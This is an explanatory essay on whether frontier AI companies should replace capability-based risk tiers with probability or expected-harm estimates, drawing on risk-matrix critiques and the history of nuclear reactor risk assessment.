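# Probability and expected-harm estimates in place of risk tiers for AI models

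## What does a risk tier report, and what would a probability report instead?

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, test each new one for dangerous abilities before release, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended network without human guidance. The company then compares the results with a policy it wrote beforehand and publishes a verdict, usually in a system card, the long technical document released with the model. The verdict is normally one of several ranked levels, such as High or Critical, and the policy sets out safeguards for each level.

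Anthropic and OpenAI published the first of these policies in late 2023. By mid-2025 more than a dozen companies had one, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" without adequate mitigation. They could state those thresholds as estimates of risk or as descriptions of what a model can do, and most chose to describe capabilities. The evaluation group METR compared twelve company policies and found capability thresholds in nine. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) repeats that count.

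Some researchers want companies to supplement or replace risk tiers with a number, either how much harm they expect a model to cause in a year or how likely the harm is to exceed a stated limit.

### Risk and capability

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as "the combination of likelihood and severity of harm". By this definition, an unlikely massacre can be a larger risk than a near-certain nuisance.

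A risk threshold limits the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. In US aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest a limit of Y percentage points on any increase in the likelihood that cybercriminals do X amount of damage with a system. A capability threshold limits what the model can do. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are more principled, but so hard to evaluate that companies should for now base decisions mainly on capability thresholds.

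A model's risk depends on more than its capability. If a model can write working attacks on software that nobody has attacked before, the harm that follows depends on who gets access, how many of them want to do damage, how often the safeguards stop them, and how well the targets are defended. A very capable model that never leaves the laboratory could easily pose less risk of misuse than a weaker one that anybody can download.

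A risk tier is a named level on a scale, with safeguards attached. Despite the name, most companies define their tiers by capability, so a model's tier mostly indicates what the model can do.

### The ladders in use

OpenAI has the most explicit tiers. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that High capability "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and that Critical capability could open "unprecedented new pathways". In biology, High means roughly that the model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. Critical means that it can help an expert develop a dangerous new one, or can carry out the whole engineering cycle without people.

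Companies are easiest to compare on cybersecurity, where Anterola and colleagues collected the wording side by side. In the table below, a zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

| Policy | Cyber level | What puts a model there |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework v2 (April 2025) | High | It "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" |
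| OpenAI, same document | Critical | It develops zero-day exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems" unaided, or devises and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework v3.0 (September 2025) | A single level | It gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks for "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 (February 2026) | None | Version 2.2 had left the threshold undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category |

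Google DeepMind's entry is the only one that concerns an outcome. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could meet OpenAI's High threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's, if it has the ability but the extra harm stays below "severe scale". Google DeepMind's wording resembles a risk threshold, but it doesn't specify how much expected harm is severe or over what period.

OpenAI added a second set of levels in May 2026, mainly to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. These levels, defined in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, are numbered 1 to 3, and OpenAI does call them "risk tiers". The name is a little misleading, because by OpenAI's own description the tiers "concretely describe things an AI system might be able to help someone do", or do by itself. The top two cyber tiers repeat the High and Critical wording almost exactly. OpenAI writes in the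 framework that it also estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control, but the tables that define the tiers contain no probabilities.

The safeguards differ by category. According to the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the 2025 framework requires security controls and, before outside release, protections against misuse for a High rating in biology or cybersecurity, but only security controls for a High rating in self-improvement. OpenAI had not yet specified its response to a Critical rating and had to work one out in 2026.

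### How a model gets its level

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. By September 1, OpenAI had said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it "now believe[s]" Astra is the first model to meet the Critical threshold, and had judged that the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release.

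That last phrase is about risk and not just capability, since it takes the safeguards into account, but it gives no number. One reader could take it to mean a one-in-a-hundred chance of a catastrophe and another a one-in-a-million chance, and neither would clearly be wrong. "Cannot rule out" is also vague, since it fits a 5% chance that Astra was Critical as well as it fits a 60% chance.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model at release as Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement. OpenAI explains that the biology rating is precautionary and that further laboratory studies might change it. So a High rating can mean either that the company believes the model has the ability or that it could not rule the ability out. Both cases call for the same safeguards, which may be sensible, but they reflect different states of knowledge.

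GPT-6.2 Astra came out about ten weeks later with the same cyber and biology ratings and a High rating in self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The tiers may not last long in their current form. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needs an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

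### Scores, probabilities and expected harm

People who find a two-tier scale too coarse often ask for something "continuous". That could mean any of several quantities, some of which do not measure risk.

OpenAI already publishes many capability scores. On a test of 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, Astra scored 55.78%, against an "indicative threshold" of 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. This score is much more precise than a "High" tier. But it measures how well Astra answers virology questions, and nobody can infer from it how many people will try to make a pathogen or how many others would die if they succeeded.

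Test scores also have problems. On another biology test, which measures tacit laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, below the 80% threshold. But it had refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted each refusal as a success, the score rose to 90%. Whether Astra crosses the threshold therefore depends on how refusals are scored. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, Astra scored 100% even at its lowest reasoning effort, so a more dangerous successor could not score higher.

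A company could also publish the probability that a model has reached a capability level, replacing "cannot rule out" with, say, 35%. That would be more candid, but it would still be the probability that the model has an ability, not that it will cause harm.

Two quantities do measure risk. Write H for the harm in a given period. The exceedance probability is the chance that H is greater than some stated amount x, or P(H > x). The expected harm is the average over all the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

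E[H] = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃ + …

where outcome i has probability pᵢ and does harm hᵢ.

The two can disagree about which model is worse. Take three imaginary models:

| Model | Harm in a year | Expected harm | Probability of more than $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% chance of a $50 billion disaster, otherwise none | $500 million | 1% |
| B | $500 million of small frauds, for certain | $500 million | 0% |
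| C | 1% chance of a $2 billion disaster, otherwise none | $20 million | 1% |

Judged by expected harm, A and B are equally bad, although only A can produce a catastrophe. Judged by the chance of passing $1 billion, A and C are equally bad, although A's disaster is 25 times the size of C's. A company that published the exceedance probability for every amount x would avoid the problem, because expected harm is the area under that curve:

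E[H] = ∫₀^∞ P(H > x) dx

In practice a handful of amounts would probably do. Most of the proposals settle for one figure or the other, and it matters which.

### What the number has to specify

Nobody can check or dispute the claim that "the risk from this model is 1%" without knowing what counts as the harm. Two recent state laws, California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier AI Act) and New York's RAISE Act, offer a threshold. Both require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, which Anterola and colleagues summarise as risks of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars in damage. Under SB 53 the damage must be to property and come from a single incident, so a year of small frauds would not qualify, however large the total. When OpenAI restates the definition in its governance framework, it mentions "greater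 than 50 fatalities" but leaves out serious injuries, so its category is narrower than the statute's.

Other official definitions require far more harm. Britain's National Risk Register, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, reserves "catastrophic" for events with more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of economic damage. The same model could therefore have a much larger probability of catastrophe under California's definition than under Britain's. California's definition is also only half of a risk threshold, because it specifies a severity but no numerical probability.

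A probability estimate also needs a stated period. A 1% chance each year, if it stays constant and the years are independent, comes to about 9.6% over a decade. For a single AI model, even a year can be too long. GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so an annual figure for one model mostly describes months in which a newer one is also on sale. The estimate therefore has to cover either the model's own time in service or all the company's models together.

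Release conditions can change a harm estimate more than the model itself does. Anterola and colleagues account for them by applying a multiplier to AI-enabled harm. It is 1 for ordinary public access through a company's servers and lower for restricted access. It can be higher than 1 for openly downloadable models, because users can copy them and strip out the safety training. An estimate for Astra should also include its safeguards, because OpenAI did not release the model without them. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of adversarial requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor. At launch, OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

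Finally, a company should specify whether its estimate counts all harm or only uplift, the part due to AI. Anterola and colleagues take the annual cost of cybercrime without AI to be about $500 billion, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If a model raised that cost by 1%, the company could truthfully report either a total of $505 billion or an uplift of $5 billion, which would give readers quite different impressions.

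Uplift also needs a comparison point. OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice create biological threats compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI. A company could instead compare with what its competitors already sell, but the Frontier Model Forum describes the resulting danger as "risk creep", where each release adds little risk to the one before while the total keeps growing. A fixed date avoids this, but it holds a company responsible for help that users could get from a competitor.

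With all of that filled in, a complete statement might read as follows (the figures are invented):

> "We estimate that releasing Model X to the public through our own servers, with the safeguards described in this system card, will raise the probability of at least one cyber incident in 2027 that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of property damage, from 2.0% to 2.4%. We also estimate that the release will add $300 million to the expected cost of cyberattacks of all sizes that year. Both estimates are relative to a world in which only the models on sale in December 2026 are available."

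A real version of this sentence would need a range around each figure. But an insurer or a regulator could dispute it and compare it with the same sentence from another company. They could not learn from it whether Model X writes zero-day exploits, as they could from a Critical rating. The company also wouldn't be committing to any safeguard by publishing it. OpenAI's tiers include that commitment, whereas somebody would still have to decide whether 0.4 percentage points is high enough to require one.

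## What is lost, and what is gained, by sorting risks into tiers?

Engineers, hospitals and armies sorted risks into levels long before AI companies did. Their usual tool is the risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis, severity on the other, and a rating such as Low, Medium or High in each cell. Louis Anthony Cox made the best-known case against it in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). His objections are mostly mathematical, and some apply to AI tiers better than others.

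### Range compression

A cell in a risk matrix might cover probabilities from 1% to 10% and losses from $1 billion to $10 billion. The smallest risk in it has an expected harm of $10 million (1% of $1 billion), and the largest, $1 billion (10% of $10 billion). Both get the same rating, although one is a hundred times the other. Cox calls this range compression. He found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

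With real data, a single tier can cover very different risks. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, built a matrix for twelve infections that a blood transfusion can pass on. Its Low category held risks from 0.003 to 3 on their scale, a thousandfold range.

Tiers distort spending because each one covers a wide range of expected harm. A company that cut a model's expected harm from $900 million to $450 million would leave it in the same tier, while a trivial improvement to a model just over the line between two tiers would earn it a better rating. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, gives an example from car safety in which moving a borderline hazard from level D to level C halves the development effort.

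Ratings also can't be added together. Vatanpour and colleagues quote a warning from the international standard on risk assessment that no particular number of low risks makes a medium one. But a company with five High models could add up their expected harms and report one total, provided it didn't count the same attack twice.

OpenAI's High tier for cybersecurity is also broad. In 2026 OpenAI put GPT-5.5 in it, along with GPT-5.5 Instant, which the *GPT‑5.5 Instant System Card* describes as the first Instant model treated as High. OpenAI called the later GPT-5.6 models "a meaningful step up in cybersecurity capability" but rated them High as well, so anybody who followed only the ratings would have seen no change.

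### Rank reversal

A matrix can also put two risks in the wrong order. Suppose it has cuts at 10% and at $10 billion:

| | Loss below $10 billion | Loss of $10 billion or more |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability of 10% or more** | Medium. Example: 11% chance of losing $1 billion (expected harm $110 million) | High |
| **Probability below 10%** | Low. Example: 9% chance of losing $9 billion (expected harm $810 million) | Medium |

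The risk with the Low rating has about seven times the expected harm of the one with the Medium rating.

Krisper repeats an example from Cox and colleagues that uses an American military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks count as frequent, but each leak from the first machine is negligible, so the first machine rates Medium and the second rates High. Yet the first machine loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

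Moving the boundaries between tiers doesn't fix this. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why. On a grid of probability against severity, a line of equal expected harm slopes downwards, because a higher probability can make up for a smaller loss. The edges of the cells are vertical or horizontal, so every edge between two ratings crosses some of these sloping lines. Close to that edge, some risks on the lower-rated side have higher expected harm than some on the higher-rated side.

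### When Cox's results hold

Cox's proofs assume that risk equals probability times severity and that the ratings are arranged on a rectangular grid. If risk is measured another way, the matrix may not be wrong. In the table above, the Medium risk has an 11% chance of costing at least $500 million and the Low risk has a 9% chance, so the matrix ranks them correctly by that measure.

How often a matrix errs depends on the risks people put into it. The worst case is a negative correlation between probability and severity, where the severe events are the rare ones. Suppose that both run from 0 to 1, that the matrix cuts each at 0.5, and that the two add up to 0.75 for every risk. A risk with severity 0.4 and probability 0.35 rates Low, and their product is 0.14. A risk with severity 0.7 and probability 0.05 rates Medium, but the product is 0.035. Every Medium risk has a smaller product than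 every Low one, so ranking them at random would be more accurate. Cox calls such a matrix "worse than useless". Vatanpour and colleagues expect negative correlation to be common, since people work hardest at making the gravest hazards rare.

Cox also set three requirements for a consistent risk matrix. Every risk in the top category should exceed every risk in the bottom one, no small change should move a risk from bottom to top without passing through the middle, and risks of equal size should get the same rating, at least at the extremes. On a three-by-three grid, only one colouring meets all three, and it puts the whole lowest-probability row in the bottom category. An event in that row gets the lowest rating however severe it is, which is awkward for anyone worried about unlikely catastrophes.

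The practical evidence against matrices is weaker than the theoretical case. In the blood data, severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as Cox's worst case requires, but the matrix still ranked the real infections correctly. Vatanpour and colleagues produced a reversal only by generating four artificial data points. They concluded that organisations should keep matrices and let them "inform, but not drive" decisions, whereas Krisper would abandon them. However, none of the twelve infections reached the top two categories, so the data were a weak test of the matrix where mistakes would do the most harm.

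Risk tiers can also be derived from probabilistic forecasts. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes a way to do this for multi-level public hazard warnings, partly to avoid perverse ratings and partly so that forecasters can check the warnings afterwards.

### From matrices to AI tiers

OpenAI's tiers have one axis, capability, so a more capable model should never land in a lower tier than a less capable one. Cox's proof of rank reversal in matrices therefore doesn't apply. But a tier read as a measure of risk leaves out a second axis, exposure, meaning who can get access to the model.

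Cox's complaint about ambiguity applies more directly. He argued that categories need interpretation and that different users can give the same risk opposite ratings. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for models that "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make known biological or chemical weapons. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, Anthropic says it is "hard to be confident" whether the model passes this threshold. The threshold for novel weapons has a similar problem. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged in another system card that, read literally, "many models already" give significant help with these weapons, but said that this reading did not match the risks the policy was about.

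*Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post by the risk-management group SaferAI, argues that every company that sets a capability threshold is also choosing how much risk to accept, "whether they realize it or not". The post describes a typical conversation about a level in Anthropic's earlier policy. One person thinks the level is too dangerous because a certain attack could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance of that at about 5%, given the safeguards, and finds 5% acceptable. They may disagree about the odds or about what is tolerable, and further tests of the model could at best settle the odds. SaferAI objects that a threshold alone hides this disagreement, and that outsiders can't challenge a judgement nobody has written down.

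### GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

Anterola and colleagues argue for common thresholds by pointing to April 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic handled strong cyber models very differently. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High on its cyber scale, which triggered extra safeguards, and it limited some of the riskiest functions to users who had passed identity checks. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so Mythos Preview triggered nothing under it, although Anterola and colleagues judge that the model met OpenAI's definition of High.

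GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were roughly comparable. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 66.7% of single attempts at expert-level hacking puzzles, give or take 15.9 points, in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Mythos Preview looked stronger on a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anterola and colleagues report that Mythos Preview completed six of ten runs and GPT-5.5 completed two. But OpenAI's system card lists one complete run for GPT-5.5, and the Institute's original post listed three for Mythos Preview, a figure that Anterola and colleagues replace with a later result. With so few attempts, six against two is weak evidence of a real difference. By a standard test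 (Fisher's exact test), two equally able models would show a gap at least that large 17% of the time.

Anthropic, the company without a tier, was stricter than the company with one. It kept Mythos Preview off general sale because of the model's cyber abilities and gave it to a small number of partners for defensive work. But Anthropic noted that this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", and nothing in that policy would have stopped it from putting the model on general sale.

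This is mostly a fault of uncoordinated tiers. If both companies had used OpenAI's scale, or the common minimum that Anterola and colleagues propose, both would have had to add safeguards. Publishing numbers would not have fixed this, because one company could have set a limit on expected harm and the other none. Anthropic instead described the risk from known biological and chemical weapons as "very low but not negligible", which is vaguer than either a tier or a number.

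Coordination would not have fixed one weakness of tiers. Both models would have been rated High, and nobody could have learned from the ratings that one had perhaps finished the network attack three times as often as the other.

### What tiers do well

The main advantage of tiers is that a company decides how it will respond to a finding before anyone knows the finding. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that safeguards against severe harms can take significant resources and lead time, so a company needs to know early what it will have to build. Without thresholds set in advance, the Forum warns, decisions "may become more ad hoc". A company with a finished model and a launch date has strong reasons to find the risk acceptable, and a written commitment makes that harder. A numerical estimate can also be tied to a commitment, but only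 if someone sets a limit, which creates two tiers, one above the limit and one below it.

Tiers also remove the need to agree on a loss figure. A company can decide that a model which breaks into hardened networks unaided needs strong security without first settling what cybercrime costs the world or how to price a death. Anterola and colleagues do try to convert harms into dollars, but they say their lowest proposed cyber threshold would stand even if those figures changed. That threshold depends on an observed change in what models can do. Two models have now completed the network attack, which none had done before 2026.

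The Forum gives several reasons to doubt risk estimates. Aviation regulators can limit risk per flight-hour because they have data on failures and understand how aircraft fail. There is little historical data on frontier AI, which could fail in unprecedented ways, and the harm depends on interactions between people and technology that are hard to model. Somebody would also have to decide how much harm is tolerable, and the Forum thinks many parties should be involved in that decision. It accepts that risk thresholds have the most direct link to harm, and that they could become a better basis for decisions if estimates improve. These difficulties are real, even though the Forum represents companies that would be subject to such limits.

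The difficulty of estimating harm is a problem for tiers too, because if nobody can estimate the harm from a High model, it is hard to know whether the High threshold is in the right place. Defenders of tiers can reasonably answer that people can often rank dangers they can't measure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes two methods that rely on this. In one, testers check whether a new model scores consistently below an older one that the company already judged safe enough to release. In the other, experts identify a bottleneck, such as the laboratory skill that most would-be poisoners lack, and testers check whether the model removes it. Neither method requires an estimate of how many people would attempt a poisoning. These methods can show that a model is no worse than an earlier one, or that an important barrier has gone, but they don't show how much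 safeguarding is enough, so SaferAI's objection still holds on that point.

Tiers have a more doubtful advantage in communication. The word "Critical" is easier to remember than a curve of exceedance probabilities, and the international standard lists ease of use and quick ranking as the strengths of matrices. But Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, ran two online experiments with 2,699 people and found that a matrix did not always convey risks better than a short text. People understood the matrix better when its levels were labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5, because each level was really a multiple of the one below. Names like High and Critical don't show how large the steps are. Probabilities can also be hard to understand. Sutherland and colleagues cite research in which engineering students struggled with negative exponents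 such as 10⁻⁴, which a catastrophe estimate might contain.

### Noise near a limit

Coarse tiers can work even when measurements are poor. Two successes in ten attempts at an attack are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, as Anterola and colleagues note. That range hardly matters for a threshold that depends only on whether a model can ever complete the attack, since all of it lies above zero. But an estimate of expected harm multiplies the success rate by the number of attacks and the damage from each, so the range alone makes the estimate uncertain by a factor of almost twenty. A company that is unsure which tier a model belongs in can also choose the higher one. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview when it applied its biological safeguards without settling whether the model had crossed the threshold.

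Noise in test results can still change the tier of a model near a threshold. Anterola and colleagues want their threshold to apply when the lower confidence bound on the success rate is above zero, so that a single lucky run can't trigger it. But they use Clopper–Pearson intervals, whose lower bound rises above zero after one success. Bad luck can also keep a model below the threshold, since a model with a true success rate of 10% will fail ten attempts in a row 35% of the time.

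A number with a limit attached behaves in the same way. Suppose the limit is $1 billion of expected harm a year, a model's true figure is $900 million, and 90% of estimates fall within a factor of three of the truth, with lognormal errors. About 44% of estimates will then exceed the limit, and two independent teams will reach opposite verdicts about half the time. If the true figure is $100 million, fewer than one estimate in a thousand will exceed the limit.

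So noise mostly causes wrong decisions close to a limit, whether the limit is on a capability or on expected harm. The range where this happens can be wider for expected harm, because estimating it takes more inputs than a capability test, including the number of attackers and the damage they do, and these are often the least certain. If estimates were good only to within a factor of ten, even the $100 million model would be estimated above the $1 billion limit about one time in twenty. In exchange, everybody could see from a published estimate of $900 million, with its range, that the decision had been a close one, which they couldn't see from a tier.

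## What happened when nuclear power and aviation adopted probabilities?

American nuclear engineers at first argued that a reactor's physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. When they could no longer say that, they had to argue that the worst accident was very unlikely, which meant estimating its probability. The regulator took about thirty years to settle on how to use these estimates, and it ended up with tiers defined by numbers.

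### Safety from barriers

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the first American nuclear regulator, relied on design-basis accidents. Engineers used their judgement to decide which accidents were credible, such as a broken coolant pipe or a loss of outside power, and a plant's designer had to show that the plant would survive each one. A meteor strike was possible but not considered credible, so nobody had to design for it. If everything else failed, a containment building was supposed to hold the radiation in.

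Early attempts to calculate the probability of a reactor disaster went badly. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016) describes a 1953 plan by the head of statistics at General Electric's Hanford reactors to estimate the probability of each small malfunction in a chain leading to disaster and then combine the estimates. General Electric gave up after eight months, partly because its statisticians didn't know the reactors and its engineers didn't know the statistics. In 1957 a government study found that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. The Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the probability of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor per year, though some of the experts refused to give a number because they thought the probability was unknowable.

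An update in 1965 went no better, according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021). A contractor first used limited operating data and could conclude only that a reactor would have a major accident at most once every 500 years, which would have allowed two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. A second estimate, which combined data with judgement, ranged from one major accident per reactor in 100 million years to one in 10 quadrillion years. The AEC's staff thought these figures useless, and the AEC never published the update.

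In 1966 experts realised that if the core of one of the new, larger reactors melted, it might burn through its vessel and breach the containment. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that until then "the consequence of even the worst accident was zero". Afterwards the industry had to say that a severe accident was possible but too improbable to worry about.

General Electric soon claimed that the odds of a reactor failing to shut down in an emergency were less than one in 400 trillion. Staff at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) thought that shutdown systems failed about one time in 1,000. E. P. Epler, a consultant, agreed with the staff's figure. He had allowed for common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent parts. A manufacturing defect had already disabled several shutdown relays in a West German reactor this way. Stephen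 Hanauer, an adviser at the AEC, told his superiors that General Electric was using "fake probabilities".

In Britain in 1967, F. R. Farmer proposed limiting the probability of an accident according to how much radiation it would release. He drew the limit as a curve and bent it to be stricter on large releases, because he believed the public minded one big accident more than many small ones. The curve set a risk threshold for accidents of every size and resembles the F/N diagram that Koessler and colleagues give as a way to draw such limits for AI.

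### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel asked to see the unpublished update. The AEC refused but promised a new study, and in 1972 it recruited Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor, to lead the work. Nearly 60 people worked on the study for about three years. The final report, the Reactor Safety Study, came out in October 1975 and is usually known by its number, WASH-1400. By then the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had replaced the AEC as regulator.

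Rasmussen's team combined event trees with fault trees. An event tree is a diagram that starts with a mishap and branches at each safety system, depending on whether the system works or fails. A fault tree is a diagram used to calculate the probability that one of those systems fails, based on the failure rates of its parts.

Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and the emergency cooling has two pumps, either of which is enough (the figures are invented). Each pump fails one time in 100. If they fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000, so a pipe break damages the core once in 10 million years. Now suppose that, one time in 1,000, a maintenance crew has made the same mistake on both pumps. The cooling then fails about 11 times in 10,000, so an analyst who left out the crew's mistake would underestimate the frequency of core damage by a factor of eleven, even with the correct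 failure rate for each pump.

The team concluded that serious accidents were more frequent than people had thought, but that most would do less harm. Small coolant leaks mattered more than anyone had realised, and the giant pipe break that designers had prepared for mattered less. This is probably the best argument for the method, because designers had concentrated on the most dramatic accident, and a list of credible accidents can't show which contributes most to the total risk.

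### The retreat of 1979

The summary published with the report stated the findings with much more certainty than the report itself. The NRC's press release put the chance that a reactor accident would fatally injure somebody living near a plant at one in five billion per year. The AEC's chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, had earlier told Congress that a major accident was as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. Critics objected that reactor analysts did not know the odds of an accident the way card players know the odds of a hand.

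After complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed seven experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. They reported in 1978 that they couldn't tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low, but that it greatly understated the uncertainty. Data were often inadequate, and the study's team couldn't quantify common-cause failures properly. The reviewers also found that the team had evaded some valid criticism and hadn't considered fires, earthquakes and human error appropriately. They still called fault and event trees the best tool available, provided there were enough data.

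The NRC accepted these findings on January 18, 1979. In a policy statement sent to Congress by its chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it did not consider the estimate of overall risk reliable. But it supported wider use of probabilistic methods. Staff could still use them to compare designs or rank accident sequences, as long as the study's probabilities weren't the main basis for a decision. Newspapers mostly reported that the NRC had disowned the study.

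By then, the NRC had used the study's numbers more to reassure people than to regulate. Stephen Lewis (1979), an NRC lawyer, circulated a survey in which staff found many documents that mentioned the study but only a few licensing matters in which it played a substantive role. They also found that most of the agency's letters on the subject didn't properly qualify the uncertainties.

Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape, while the operators' controls indicated that it was closed. The accident was a small leak made worse by human error, and Lewis's group had cited both as areas where the study showed existing regulations were inadequate. The study had examined only two reactors, neither of them at Three Mile Island, and had not predicted this particular accident. But its reputation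 recovered because it had pointed to the right kind of accident, which the design-basis approach had not done.

Regulators could also be slow to act on a good estimate. The study had identified a complete loss of electrical power as another important route to core damage, but the NRC didn't issue a rule about it until 1988.

### Predicted and observed core damage

In the 1980s the NRC adopted a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of accidental death from other causes. Since deaths are hard to calculate for each plant, the NRC mostly uses the frequency of core damage instead. The best-known figure is once in 10,000 years. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a paper on managing high-risk AI, says reactor designs must show an expected frequency below that. For existing plants the NRC treats the figure more as a warning level. If a plant's frequency may be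 considerably higher, the owner should look for ways to reduce it.

The summary of the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. This can be compared roughly with what has happened since:

| | Core damage per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| Estimate in the 1975 study | 1 in 20,000 |
| Later American benchmark | Below 1 in 10,000 |
| American power reactors since 1975: one accident in roughly 5,000 reactor-years | 1 in 5,000 |
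| World record: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years | 1 in 4,000 |

The observed rates look worse than the predictions, but they rest on very few events. Even if the 1975 estimate was right, there was about a 22% chance of at least one American accident by now. The world figure also depends on how the accidents are counted. One tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so they could count as one accident, which would bring the rate down to about one in 6,700. The Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design that American rules never covered. On the other hand, the table leaves out some smaller, early reactors whose fuel partly melted. The record rules out estimates like one in 400 trillion, but there are too few accidents to distinguish one in 5,000 from one in 20,000 with much confidence.

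Robert Budnitz, who served on Lewis's group and later worked for the NRC, said forty years afterwards that the study's frequencies were "more or less right". He was hardly neutral, although he had also signed the criticisms. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of the industry, has objected that plant risk assessments assume workers make far fewer mistakes than they do in practice, and the Three Mile Island accident gives weight to that objection.

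### Tiers made from estimates

The NRC now sorts many of its estimates into tiers. When inspectors find that a plant's owner has done something badly, they work out how much it raised the frequency of core damage above that plant's baseline. The result gets a colour. The current cut-offs, in the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026), took effect in May 2026:

| Colour | Increase in core damage frequency per year | Safety significance |
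|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 | Very low |
| White | Above that, up to 1 in 100,000 | Low |
| Yellow | Above that, up to 1 in 10,000 | Moderate |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 | High |

For large early releases of radiation, each cut-off is ten times stricter.

For example, suppose a plant normally has a core damage frequency of 2 in 100,000 per year, and a faulty procedure leaves a backup pump broken for a month. While the pump is broken, the frequency rises to 8 in 100,000 per year. The increase is 6 in 100,000 per year for a twelfth of a year, or 5 in a million, so the finding is White. The NRC uses the colour to help decide how closely to supervise the plant.

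These bands still compress risks, since each of the middle two covers a tenfold range. But each colour is based on a numerical estimate, so the NRC can tell a White finding that is almost Green from one that is almost Yellow. OpenAI's High and Critical tiers have no such estimate. The bands also measure something like uplift, because they include only the increase in risk that the owner's failure caused.

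Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC sorts planned changes to a plant into three regions by how much they would raise its core damage frequency. If the increase is less than one in a million per year, the NRC will consider the change, usually without asking for the plant's total core damage frequency. If the increase is between one in a million and one in 100,000, the owner must also show that the total is below one in 10,000. The NRC would not normally consider a larger increase.

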